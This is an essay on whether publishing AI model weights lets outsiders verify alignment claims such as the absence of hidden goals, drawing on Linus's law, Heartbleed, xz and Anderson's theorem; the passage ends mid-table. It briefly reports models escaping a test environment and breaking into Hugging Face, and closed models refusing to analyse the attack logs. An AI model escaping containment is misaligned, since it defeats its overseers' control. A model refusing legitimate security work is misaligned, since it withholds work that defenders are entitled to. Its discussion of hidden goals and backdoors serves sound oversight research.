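# Open weights and the many-eyes argument for public scrutiny of AI alignment

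## Open weights and the many-eyes argument

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model acquires during training, and together with the code that runs the model, they determine its output for any given input. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, defines weights as learned parameters that overlay the model's architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published the weights of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to the output.

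Supporters of publishing model weights give several reasons, most of them economic, but one concerns trust. Developers make claims about how their models will behave, and the public has little means of checking them. If the weights are public, independent researchers can examine the models themselves, and people no longer have to take the developer's word. Programmers first made this "many-eyes" argument about open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, and defenders of open-weight AI have since adopted it.

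### Alignment claims and access

A model is aligned to the extent that it has the aims and dispositions its developer meant it to have. These terms imply nothing about consciousness. A model has a disposition to flatter, for example, if it reliably flatters people across many conversations. An alignment claim is a claim that a model has the aims or dispositions its developer says it has, such as that it pursues no hidden goal, or that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

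Such claims are harder to check than claims about ability. If a developer reports that a model solves 80% of a finite set of mathematics problems, anyone with the problems and the model can repeat the test. A claim about hidden goals covers situations nobody has tried, including some nobody has thought of. One clear counterexample is enough to refute it. Well-behaved replies can't prove it, however many there are, but a well-targeted search that finds no counterexample can make it more credible.

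How well an outsider can direct the search depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The developer may change the model between tests, or filter what passes between the model and the user. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) note in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers disclose little about whether they alter or filter prompts and outputs. White-box access means access to the weights and to the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. A researcher with this access can record that activity, change it and see how the output changes, retrain the model on new examples, or run the same unaltered copy ten thousand times without asking permission.

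Publishing the weights gives white-box access to everyone who has the hardware to run the model. Some commercial services offer an intermediate level of access. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that OpenAI lets customers retrain its models through its own interface while keeping the weights private, but restricts the data they may use and requires them to store it on OpenAI's servers.

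### Degrees of release

Developers who call a model "open" may have released quite different things. The Model Openness Framework, by White of the Linux Foundation and others, lists 17 components of a model's development, from the architecture to the training data, and sorts releases into three classes by how many of these components they include. Ordinary commercial access falls below all three classes, since customers can only send requests to the model on the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface). The table shows the classes and what each degree of release lets an outsider do to check an alignment claim.

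| Degree of release | What outsiders receive | Nearest class in the framework | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Replies from a model on the developer's servers | None | Question the model and record its replies |
| Weights | Architecture, final weights, test results and summary documents | Class III, Open Model | Run the model privately, record its internal activity, retrain it |
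| Weights with code | All of the above, with the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data | Class II, Open Tooling | Repeat the developer's own tests and read how the training worked |
| Full training record | All of the above, with the training data, the code that prepared it, and copies of the weights from intermediate stages | Class I, Open Science | Look for the origin of a behaviour in the data and follow its growth during training |

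For the many-eyes argument, the important distinction is between Class III and the classes above it. A Class III release contains enough for people to study, modify and build on a model, but White and colleagues write that it lacks "the transparency needed to confirm all claims made by the producer". A Class II release lets outsiders test a developer's claims, though it still doesn't include the training data. These judgements apply to all claims, including benchmark scores. If published weights alone are not enough to confirm all of those, a claim about hidden goals is probably at least as hard to confirm.

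White and colleagues also separate completeness, which is how many components a developer releases, from openness, which is whether each component's licence permits free use. A model with a restrictive licence gets no class, however much its developer has published. Completeness matters more to someone who wants to inspect a model. For instance, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which affects Meta's rivals but hardly affects a researcher looking for a hidden goal.

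Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, a system counts as open source only if its developer releases the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot lawfully or practically share, as long as it describes where the data came from and how it selected and processed them. The definition falls between Class II and Class I because it requires far more information about the data than the summary card required by Class III and Class II, but does not require the datasets themselves.

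Few prominent models come with the data description the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that did. Some models are fully documented. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2, as released with training data and code, and Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen as released with weights only. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with a good part of their data published. So when companies and officials debate "open" AI in 2026, they are mostly debating weights without a training record, and the many-eyes argument has to hold for models released that way.

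Even a full training record leaves out part of the AI system that the public uses. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components, including the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation), the records of how the system operates, and the people who build it. A researcher who downloads weights can examine the model, but not the whole product that a company has built around it for chatbot users.

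The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, a gap of eight points, or roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match scores the closed frontier had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured a longer lag of half a year or slightly more for hacking and related skills. The models that anyone can examine are therefore powerful enough for their alignment to matter, but the strongest models remain closed, and outsiders can apply what they learn from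 open weights to those models only by inference.

### From Linux to the open letter of July 2026

The phrase "many eyes" goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond's book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999). In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system written by volunteers over the internet, worked as well as it did. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, released new versions of its core system often, sometimes more than once a day around 1991, and let users find what was wrong with them. The usual view was that a small group should build complicated software in private, like a cathedral, and release it rarely, after long debugging.

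Raymond condensed the lesson into a maxim, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named it Linus's law. Just before the maxim, he wrote a longer and more careful version, that if the base of beta-testers and co-developers is large enough, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". This version allows for exceptions and counts only people who run the program and can read and change its code.

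Raymond first wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it, and he thought finding it was harder. Raymond accepted the correction and said that both tasks tend to happen quickly when many people take part.

Raymond's proposed mechanism depends on variety among users and developers. Each new user stresses a program in a slightly different way, and each co-developer brings different tools and ways of thinking. Adding another person may not make the deepest bug any simpler, but it raises the chance that someone will find it easy. Debugging is easy to divide among many people because they must report to a coordinator but hardly need to talk to one another. Contributors also select themselves, and those who use the software, learn how it works and submit a plausible fix have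 already shown some competence.

Raymond offered Linux itself as evidence. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, with so many people changing it, should have collapsed under undiscovered deep bugs. This argument rests on one success and concerns faults that users notice, such as crashes and corrupted files, which give them a reason to complain. Raymond's chapter deals with reliability and makes no argument about flaws that cause no trouble in ordinary use. Heartbleed, which was present in widely used open-source encryption code for about two years, later became the best-known example of such a flaw.

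Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the argument to AI in July 2024 in a statement accompanying one of the company's Llama releases. He compared open models to Linux and argued that they could be safer than closed ones. Nobel and colleagues think the comparison has some merit. Outsiders can attack an open model to find its weaknesses, test its replies for prejudice and publish the results, whereas with a closed model they can only trust the company. But Nobel and colleagues also think the comparison is weaker than it looks, because outsiders without the training data can often see that a model has some habit but only guess at its origin. Their example is chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may stem from formal Nigerian English in the training data.

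The fullest recent statement of the analogy is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. It opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose software came to support most of the internet. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They say open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

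The letter does not use the word "alignment". Only two of its ten paragraphs deal with safety and security, and they do so in general terms; the others concern access, competition, customers' control over their own systems, and policy. The letter also combines two arguments that should be kept separate. One is that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. In an example from that month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the task and the company turned to open models that it could run itself. This is a good reason to have open models available, but it has no bearing on whether anyone has checked those models for hidden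 aims, which is the concern of the many-eyes argument.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes Microsoft as the letter's organiser and reads the letter as an attempt to head off restrictions. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed later, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign.

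Most of these companies stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, and Axios notes that each new model adds to demand for them. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are working to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so people who run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Replit, which builds a programming service on other companies' models, gets lower prices and more control. OpenAI is the odd case, since it earns its money from closed models. Forlini suspects that it fears a government that decides which models companies may offer, though that is a journalist's reading of its motives. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells closed models and has reason to worry about free competitors.

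A signatory's financial interest does not make the argument wrong, but it makes the signature weaker evidence. A chip maker profits when people run a model, whether or not any of them examines it, so a long list of signatories is no evidence that anyone examines it.

### Amodei's objection

A year before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected the analogy in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast*, published on 30 July 2025. Amodei said that one can see the source code of open-source software, whereas "here we can't see inside the model", and that people often call such models "open weights" instead for this reason. He added that many of the benefits of open source, such as the way many people's contributions add up, do not carry over in the same way.

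Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had called open source a "red herring" because language models are opaque. But in the transcript on The Singju Post, opacity is only one of several reasons he gave, and he used the phrase mainly about competition. Kantrowitz had asked whether free models might take Anthropic's customers, and Amodei replied that what matters to him about a rival's model is how good it is, and that someone must still pay to run it. In the same answer he mentioned that Anthropic was looking at ways to let cloud customers investigate a model's internal activity, which would make little sense if they could learn nothing from it.

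Taken literally, Amodei's objection is false, because anyone who downloads the weights can see every number in the model and watch every intermediate result. But Amodei could reasonably mean that nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers, so they name the parts and comment on their purpose. Training adjusts weights automatically, and no one labels them. Raymond's co-developers could open a file and follow the steps that led to a crash, whereas a researcher with a model's weights must first work out what the parts do. Interpretability is the field that attempts this. The strength of the objection depends on how much interpretability can recover, which is an empirical question.

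Three days after the July 2026 letter, Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, which does not repeat the point about seeing inside. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Instead of relying on either assumption, he asked for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Assurance would then come from required tests instead of the volunteer scrutiny on which the many-eyes argument relies.

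### The argument in five premises

For the argument to deliver a verdict on a model's alignment, five things have to be true.

1. Contents: release gives outsiders what they need to check the alignment claim.
2. Detection: competent people who check would find a serious flaw if there were one.
3. Attention: enough such people do check.
4. Correction: they publish their findings, and the findings lead to repair or restraint.
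5. Reliance: the public can learn the result and is right to rely on it.

For Linux in the early 1990s, most of this took almost no extra effort. The source code was the whole program, and the people who read it could understand it. They paid attention because they used the system every day and its faults annoyed them. Torvalds received the fixes and could release a corrected version within hours. Reliance was barely a separate issue, because the users who needed to trust the system were largely the people who had debugged it.

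Each of these conditions changes when applied to claims about a language model's aims. Under Contents, the material a researcher needs depends on the claim. Checking whether a model refuses requests for bomb-making instructions takes little more than its replies, while checking for a goal planted during training may require the weights and perhaps the training data. Amodei's objection concerns Detection, because he accepts that outsiders have the material but denies that they can read it. Attention can no longer depend on users being annoyed by a flaw, since a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances won't bother anyone until those circumstances arise. Correction has to deal with copies that the developer cannot recall. Reliance still involves trusting someone, because most members of the public will never examine a model themselves, so anyone making the argument has to explain why a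 reviewer's word is better than a developer's.

Much of the appeal of the many-eyes argument comes from confusing inspectability with scrutiny. A model is inspectable if people with access and tools could examine it. It receives scrutiny only when competent people actually do. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and within days 100,000 people download them and use the model to summarise their email. If none of them tests it for a hidden goal, the model is fully inspectable but has received no scrutiny relevant to the company's alignment claim. Publishing the weights makes the model inspectable immediately, but scrutiny also requires people with the skill, the time and a reason to look.

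The argument also has two possible conclusions: that releasing a model's weights lets the public verify its alignment, or the much weaker claim that release exposes some flaws that would otherwise stay hidden.

The strong conclusion needs all five premises, because it draws an inference from silence. If researchers have had the weights for a year and reported nothing serious, the public is supposed to conclude that the model is probably sound. A little arithmetic shows when that inference is good. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the model has a serious flaw. Let *d* be the probability that, if the flaw exists, somebody looks for it, finds it and publishes the finding. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability that the flaw is there even though nobody has reported one is

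*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* starts at 20%, a figure invented for illustration. If *d* is 90%, a year of silence lowers the probability of a flaw to about 2%. But *d* is the product of several probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that competent people look for this sort of flaw, an 80% chance that they find it if they look, and a 90% chance that they publish what they find, *d* is only 36%, even though none of the three figures is very low. A year of silence then lowers the probability of a flaw only to about 14%. Someone who assumes *d* is 90% when it is 36% will be far too confident that there is no flaw. The number of downloads matters only insofar as it raises the chance that a competent person looks.

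The weak conclusion requires much less. It holds if release allows researchers to find even one serious flaw that the developer's staff, paid auditors and black-box testers would have missed or kept quiet about. A fault that any customer could have found by typing questions into the developer's website therefore does not count in favour of publishing the weights. One documented case that meets this condition is enough to establish the weak conclusion, without any assumption about what other reviewers overlooked.

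The signatories of the July 2026 letter mostly keep to wording that fits the weak conclusion, saying that openness allows people to examine models and that safety may depend on it. The promise that the public need not take the developer's word is a version of the strong conclusion. If only the weak conclusion holds, finding otherwise hidden flaws is a benefit of release, which a government can weigh against the drawbacks. A government would need the strong conclusion to accept release as a substitute for the mandatory testing that Amodei proposes.

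## The Heartbleed flaw and what it shows about open code

In April 2014 the programmers who maintain OpenSSL announced a flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, that had been in their code for more than two years. OpenSSL is a free, open-source encryption library that programmers build into other software. In 2014 many web servers used OpenSSL for the encrypted connections that browsers mark with a padlock, which follow a standard called TLS. Email, private networks and Android phones also relied on it. Anyone could read the code, and banks, governments and most large internet companies had reason to want it read, so if the many-eyes argument held for any software, it should have held for OpenSSL.

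### How the flaw worked

TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one computer check that the other is still connected. One side sends a short message containing some data and the data's length, and the other side sends the data back. If a browser sends "hello" and gives its length as 5 characters, the server replies "hello". OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send "hello", give its length as 60,000 characters, and receive "hello" followed by almost 60,000 characters of whatever came next in the server's memory.

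The message's length field was only two bytes, which limited each reply to about 64 kilobytes, but an attacker could repeat the request, as the CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSL TLS heartbeat extension read overflow discloses sensitive information* (2014) warned. The leaked memory might contain users' passwords or the private key a site uses to prove its identity. The fix added a check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its contents.

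Ordinary users could not have noticed this flaw. Software that works correctly states the right length and gets the right answer, so nothing crashed and nobody complained. To find the flaw, somebody had to read the code with security in mind or deliberately send the program malformed messages.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs the flaw's history. OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat feature on 31 December 2011 and released it on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its servers that day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The next day Codenomicon, a security consulting firm, independently found the same flaw. OpenSSL published a repaired version and a warning on 7 April.

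Nobody knows exactly how many sites were vulnerable, because many of the largest repaired their servers before researchers could scan them. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The upper figure includes every site that supported the heartbeat and ran server software known to be affected. The lower figure includes only sites that ran affected server software and supported newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. About two million servers across the internet were still vulnerable two days after the announcement.

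Attackers also learned of the flaw when it was published. In traffic recorded at four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but attempts began within a day and eventually came from almost 700 sources. The 100 most popular sites had all installed the repair within 48 hours, but 3% of encrypted sites in the top million still had not done so nearly two months later. Many others installed it without also replacing their private keys, which attackers might already have copied, and the certificates that authenticate those keys. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

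### What the project lived on

Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, described its finances that month in the essay *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride*, which Zeus News carries in full. The project's foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Stephen Henson was the only team member who worked on OpenSSL without another full-time job. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time people.

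Poul-Henning Kamp, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, estimated in *Quality Software Costs Money* that the donations could buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time. The code ran to more than half a million lines, so reading all of it once a year would mean reading seven lines a second.

Kamp's figure is a fair measure of what the public gave, but it understates the foundation's income. The foundation also sold support contracts and consulting at $250 an hour, though its revenue never reached $1 million in a year. Marquess explained that customers paid for specific things, such as a new feature or a government certification, and almost never for tidying the existing code or reviewing it for flaws. The US Defense Department spent substantial sums over a decade on certifying OpenSSL, but in his view this did nothing to improve the code and took scarce time away from work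 on it.

### Three readings of the failure

Critics concluded that openness had failed, because the faulty code had been public for two years and nobody had reported it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) two days after the flaw was announced, in answer to people who still called open-source software inherently more secure. "What matters is that people really look," he said, adding that they also need automated analysis tools. He thought few programmers were qualified to look, since most, however brilliant, had never learned security.

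Raymond defended the law within weeks. According to DesdeLinux's *With many glances, all mistakes will be obvious*, he replied that critics were giving too much weight to the visible flaw and too little to the likelihood that comparable closed software contained worse, undiscovered ones. The security analyst Dan Geer partly agreed with him. Schneier on Security's *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (2014) quotes him as writing that the public would not have known about Heartbleed if the code had been closed, but that openness had proved "no talisman against error".

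Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, conceded more. At a conference in February 2015, he asked why such damaging flaws were turning up in open code if Linus's law was true, and answered that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Kerner, 2015, *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*).

Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the faulty code, had already said that he and a reviewer missed the error and that the project needed more reviewers. Zemlin's answer can still look like an excuse. Bruce Byfield objected in Datamation that this reasoning is circular, because if every surviving flaw proves that too few people were looking, no flaw can count against the law.

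The argument is no longer circular if there is evidence of how hard people were looking that does not depend on the flaw itself. For OpenSSL there is a fair amount, much of it in James Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Walden found that only 51 people had contributed code in the sixteen years before Heartbleed, and that the project had a backlog of almost 1,500 unresolved reports. Its developers had once used Coverity, a service that automatically scans code for errors, but their notes on code changes do not mention it between January 2009 and May 2014, a month after Heartbleed was announced. The flaw was both introduced and discovered during that gap. A scan might still have missed it, because tools of that kind had trouble with errors like Heartbleed.

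Some people did examine the code, however. Marquess pointed out that the programmer who wrote the faulty code had also helped write the heartbeat standard, that the OpenSSL team had reviewed his work, and that security researchers had studied OpenSSL closely enough to publish papers about it. Any of them would have gained a reputation by finding the flaw. Theo de Raadt, founder of the OpenBSD operating system, blamed an earlier design decision. By Byfield's account, he said that OpenSSL managed its own memory for speed, which bypassed a standard memory library's protections against this kind of leak. A reviewer checking one new feature line by line could easily have overlooked that decision.

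Attention and Detection therefore both failed, while Access did not. Attention probably failed worse, since Mehta and Codenomicon found the flaw separately within two weeks of each other, which suggests that a competent person searching in the right way could find it.

### Closed code in the same year

Raymond's reply depends on a claim about closed software, and two flaws that Microsoft repaired in November 2014 allow a rough check. One was in Schannel, the part of Windows that does the same job as OpenSSL. US-CERT's *Microsoft Secure Channel (Schannel) Vulnerability (CVE-2014-6321)* (2014) reported that an attacker could use it to run their own programs on someone else's machine, which is worse than reading its memory. The affected versions went back to Windows Server 2003, so the error was about eleven years old if it was in that product from the start. The other flaw was in code that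 Internet Explorer relied on, and IBM X-Force (2014), the research team that reported it, traced it back at least 19 years, to Windows 95.

Both cases support Raymond's view that closed code is no safer, but they offer less support for the idea that people find flaws because code is open. Microsoft said its own staff found the Schannel flaw in a security assessment. IBM's researchers found the other flaw from outside the company, even though Microsoft did not publish the product's source code. Geer was probably too sure that a closed Heartbleed would have stayed unknown.

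Openness made a clearer difference to what the public could learn afterwards. Anyone can find out when the Heartbleed error entered OpenSSL, who wrote it and what the repair changed. People outside Microsoft could install the Schannel repair but could not trace the flaw's history, and even how it was found is unclear. In *How bad is the SCHANNEL vulnerability (CVE-2014-6321) patched in MS14-066?*, Ullrich (2014) noted that Microsoft's bulletin described the flaw as privately reported, that a company blog post said staff had found it internally, and that the page where Microsoft thanks outside researchers listed no source. Cisco's security team believed that Microsoft had filed several flaws under one CVE number.

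Three flaws cannot show which kind of software is safer in general. That takes statistics from many projects, and OpenSSL's later history shows that the simplest statistic, the number of known flaws, can be misleading.

### Paying people to look

After Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about 200 small donations in a week, totaling about $9,000. The Linux Foundation responded on a larger scale by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies to support open-source projects that the internet depends on. The initiative paid for a code audit and two full-time OpenSSL developers, and donations paid for two more developers. According to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*, the initiative funded Henson and Andy Polyakov, both already key maintainers, and the money also allowed the team to hold its first meeting in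 15 years. Zemlin told IT World Canada that the grants had no conditions.

Walden followed the project through 2019. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them full-time. It began to require a core member's approval for every change, and later the approval of two people. The number of monthly changes to the code more than tripled. The developers cut the code by about a tenth by deleting obsolete parts, and increased the number of automated tests from 42 to 152. They also began fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the code large amounts of malformed input, which can expose errors like Heartbleed. People have since also used AI systems to look for such flaws.

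The project published 91 flaws between 2014 and 2016, more than in its entire earlier history. Only five were in code written after Heartbleed, and the other 86 were in older code that had been open to everyone. Walden's figures for flaws per year, and for their average severity on the industry's ten-point scale, are as follows.

| Period | Flaws reported per year | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
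| Last four years before Heartbleed | 7.0 | 5.45 |
| 2014–2016 | 30.3 | 5.25 |
| 2017–2019 | 7.3 | 4.18 |

The first and last rows show almost the same number of flaws per year, but for different reasons. Before Heartbleed, people reported few flaws because hardly anyone was searching. After 2016, reports were few even though the project had paid staff, regular fuzz testing and outside audits, so there were probably fewer serious flaws left to find. Walden concludes that a low count may just mean that a project puts little effort into searching, and suggests that activity and working practices may be better signs of security.

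The strong form of the many-eyes argument relies on inferring from a lack of reported problems that there are none, and OpenSSL shows that this inference can go badly wrong. In 2013 the public had good reason to believe that somebody had checked OpenSSL, and the small number of reported flaws seemed to confirm it. People may make the same mistake about a popular open-weight model with no reported hidden goals. To judge what the lack of reports means, they would need to know who had searched, for what, and how.

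Most of the scrutiny that worked was paid work. Mehta was a Google employee, and Codenomicon was a business. Only sixteen of OpenSSL's flaw reports up to 2019 name the technique used to find the flaw. All sixteen name fuzz testing, and nine credit a service that Google runs. In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the programmer Jeff Atwood concluded that projects have to pay people to review their code. He distinguished people who use a program from people who study its code, and thought that only a tiny fraction of programmers had the skills to audit someone else's work for security.

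Walden's study cannot show that money alone made the difference. Heartbleed made OpenSSL both famous and able to attract funding in the same month, so security researchers had a new reason to look at it whether or not anyone paid them. The number of people contributing code rose from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 after it, although 331 of the later group made just one change. Walden also studied only one project and interviewed only one of its developers. Still, the lasting changes, such as compulsory review and regular testing, needed people working on the project every week, and donations of $2,000 a year had never been enough to pay for them.

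Even paid reviewers find only some of the flaws. An audit in 2016 reported four potentially serious problems, but only one of OpenSSL's published flaw reports credits the auditors. A later audit went better, finding two flaws in a new version before its release, so the team could fix them before anyone depended on the code. Atwood worried that paying a reward for each flaw encourages researchers to keep discoveries secret until they can collect, and overwhelms small projects with worthless reports from people hoping for a fee.

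The money also came late, and it went first to OpenSSL, where the flaw had just been found. Kamp complained in 2014 that many other open-source projects were just as short of staff and funds, and that projects tend to get security funding only after a disaster.

One of the projects that remained short-staffed was xz, a widely used compression tool. Someone spent about two years winning its maintainer's trust and then, in 2024, planted a concealed back door. A Microsoft engineer found it within weeks, before it had reached most systems, because he was curious about a delay of about half a second. Heartbleed was an accident that nobody had tried to hide. A goal deliberately trained into a model would be more like the xz back door, since whoever put it there would have planned for reviewers.

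## Whether more reviewers find more flaws in software

OpenSSL's history alone cannot show how much the number of reviewers matters. Researchers have studied this question more directly, using mathematical models of testing, payments to people who report bugs, and the change histories of large projects. Their results give some support to Linus's law, but less to the idea that having many reviewers is enough.

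### Anderson's equivalence theorem

Attackers can read published code as easily as defenders can, so openness might help both sides. In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved a theorem that openness helps them equally under ideal conditions. He explained it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He used "open" broadly, for any system whose flaws are easier to find and fix, whether because its source code is public or for another reason.

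He modelled testing as a long series of random trials. Each bug has its own rate, Eᵢ, which is the chance that a single test exposes it. The probability that bug *i* survives *t* tests is

e^(−Eᵢt)

A bug that shows up in one test out of 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 tests, but less than a 1% chance of going undetected in 5,000.

The failure rate of the whole system is the sum of the rates of all its bugs, each multiplied by the probability that the bug is still there:

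Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

Here *K* is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. The sum is close to K/t because testers have usually found the bugs with rates far above 1/t, while bugs with rates far below 1/t rarely cause failures. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from bugs with rates near 1/t. Anderson and two colleagues had shown that in well-tested software each tenfold range of rates contains about the same number of bugs, and adding up their contributions gives K/t. The approximation holds when the number of tests is much larger than the original number of bugs but much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

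Reliability therefore grows only in proportion to the testing. Engineers had already noticed that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for an average of 100,000 hours between failures. Testing also has diminishing returns in this model, because testers find new bugs at the same falling rate, K/t. They find about as many new bugs between 1,000 and 10,000 hours of testing as between 10,000 and 100,000.

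Now suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Each remaining bug shows up at the lower rate Eᵢ/λ, which by itself would make the system fail λ times less often. But the testers are working without the code too, so *t* tests achieve only what t/λ tests achieved before, and more bugs remain. Together the two changes give

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

and λ cancels out.

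Anderson gave the example of two bugs, one that takes ten minutes to find and another that takes 42 minutes. If hiding the code makes bugs five times harder to find, testers need 50 minutes for the first and three and a half hours for the second. They remove fewer bugs in the same time, but an attacker without the code also needs five times as long to find each remaining bug. After 10,000 hours of testing, both the open and the closed version run for about 10,000 hours between failures.

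A company might hope to avoid this result by giving the code only to its own testers. Then λ does not cancel, and the failure rate falls to K/(λt). Anderson thought this advantage would be short-lived for a large commercial product. A few dozen employees may test the code for months, but then tens of thousands of outside users try the product without seeing the code, and their combined effort soon outweighs the employees'. He thought this would be true even if λ were 100, and he cited an estimate of only 3 to 5 for mature software.

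The theorem compares an open and a closed system that have had the same amount of testing. It is therefore compatible with Raymond's argument that openness attracts more testers and so increases *t*. If publishing the code doubled the amount of useful testing, the failure rate would fall by half. If nobody did any extra testing, publication would make no difference in the long run.

### Where real systems depart from the model

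Anderson's proof relies on four assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and follow the same distribution, testers find them at random, and developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson did not think real systems satisfied all four. He compared his theorem to the economic result that different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions, which is useful mainly for showing auction designers which conditions to worry about.

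Bugs are often related, so finding one makes the next easier to find. The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years but had drawn little attention outside the industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. A model with a single hidden goal would raise a different problem, because averages over many bugs do not apply to one.

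Testers try whatever interests them or suits their equipment rather than searching at random. A program that seems very reliable to one tester may show several bugs as soon as another takes over. Volunteers mostly want to fix failures that irritate them. Anderson doubted that they would give the code for, say, smartcard readers as much concentrated attention as a hostile government could. He also noted that flaws often turn up in the dull parts of a product, perhaps because teams give that work to their least experienced programmers.

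Vendors can take a long time to repair flaws. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Some vendors repaired security flaws only after television publicity. Anderson wrote that the US government preferred to hear about flaws in some products first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

Openness may also change *K* or the quality of the testing. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, and users of open software may be better at reporting faults. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If all users were equally effective testers, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing.

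Reviewers' motivation also matters. Anderson thought that evaluators paid by a vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than rivals, or research students who wanted glory. In the early 1990s, the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

One of Anderson's calculations applies to both open and closed systems. In his example, a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and so has very little chance of having removed the one the attacker found. Anyone who wants to declare a system free of serious flaws is in the defender's position.

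### Open and closed products compared

If the theorem is roughly right, open and closed products should have similar security records. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared eight open and nine closed products that did similar jobs, such as the browsers Firefox and Internet Explorer. He used flaws listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database up to January 2009 and checked by hand whether the vendors had repaired them. Each figure below is the median across products.

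| Measure | Open products | Closed products |
|---|---|---|
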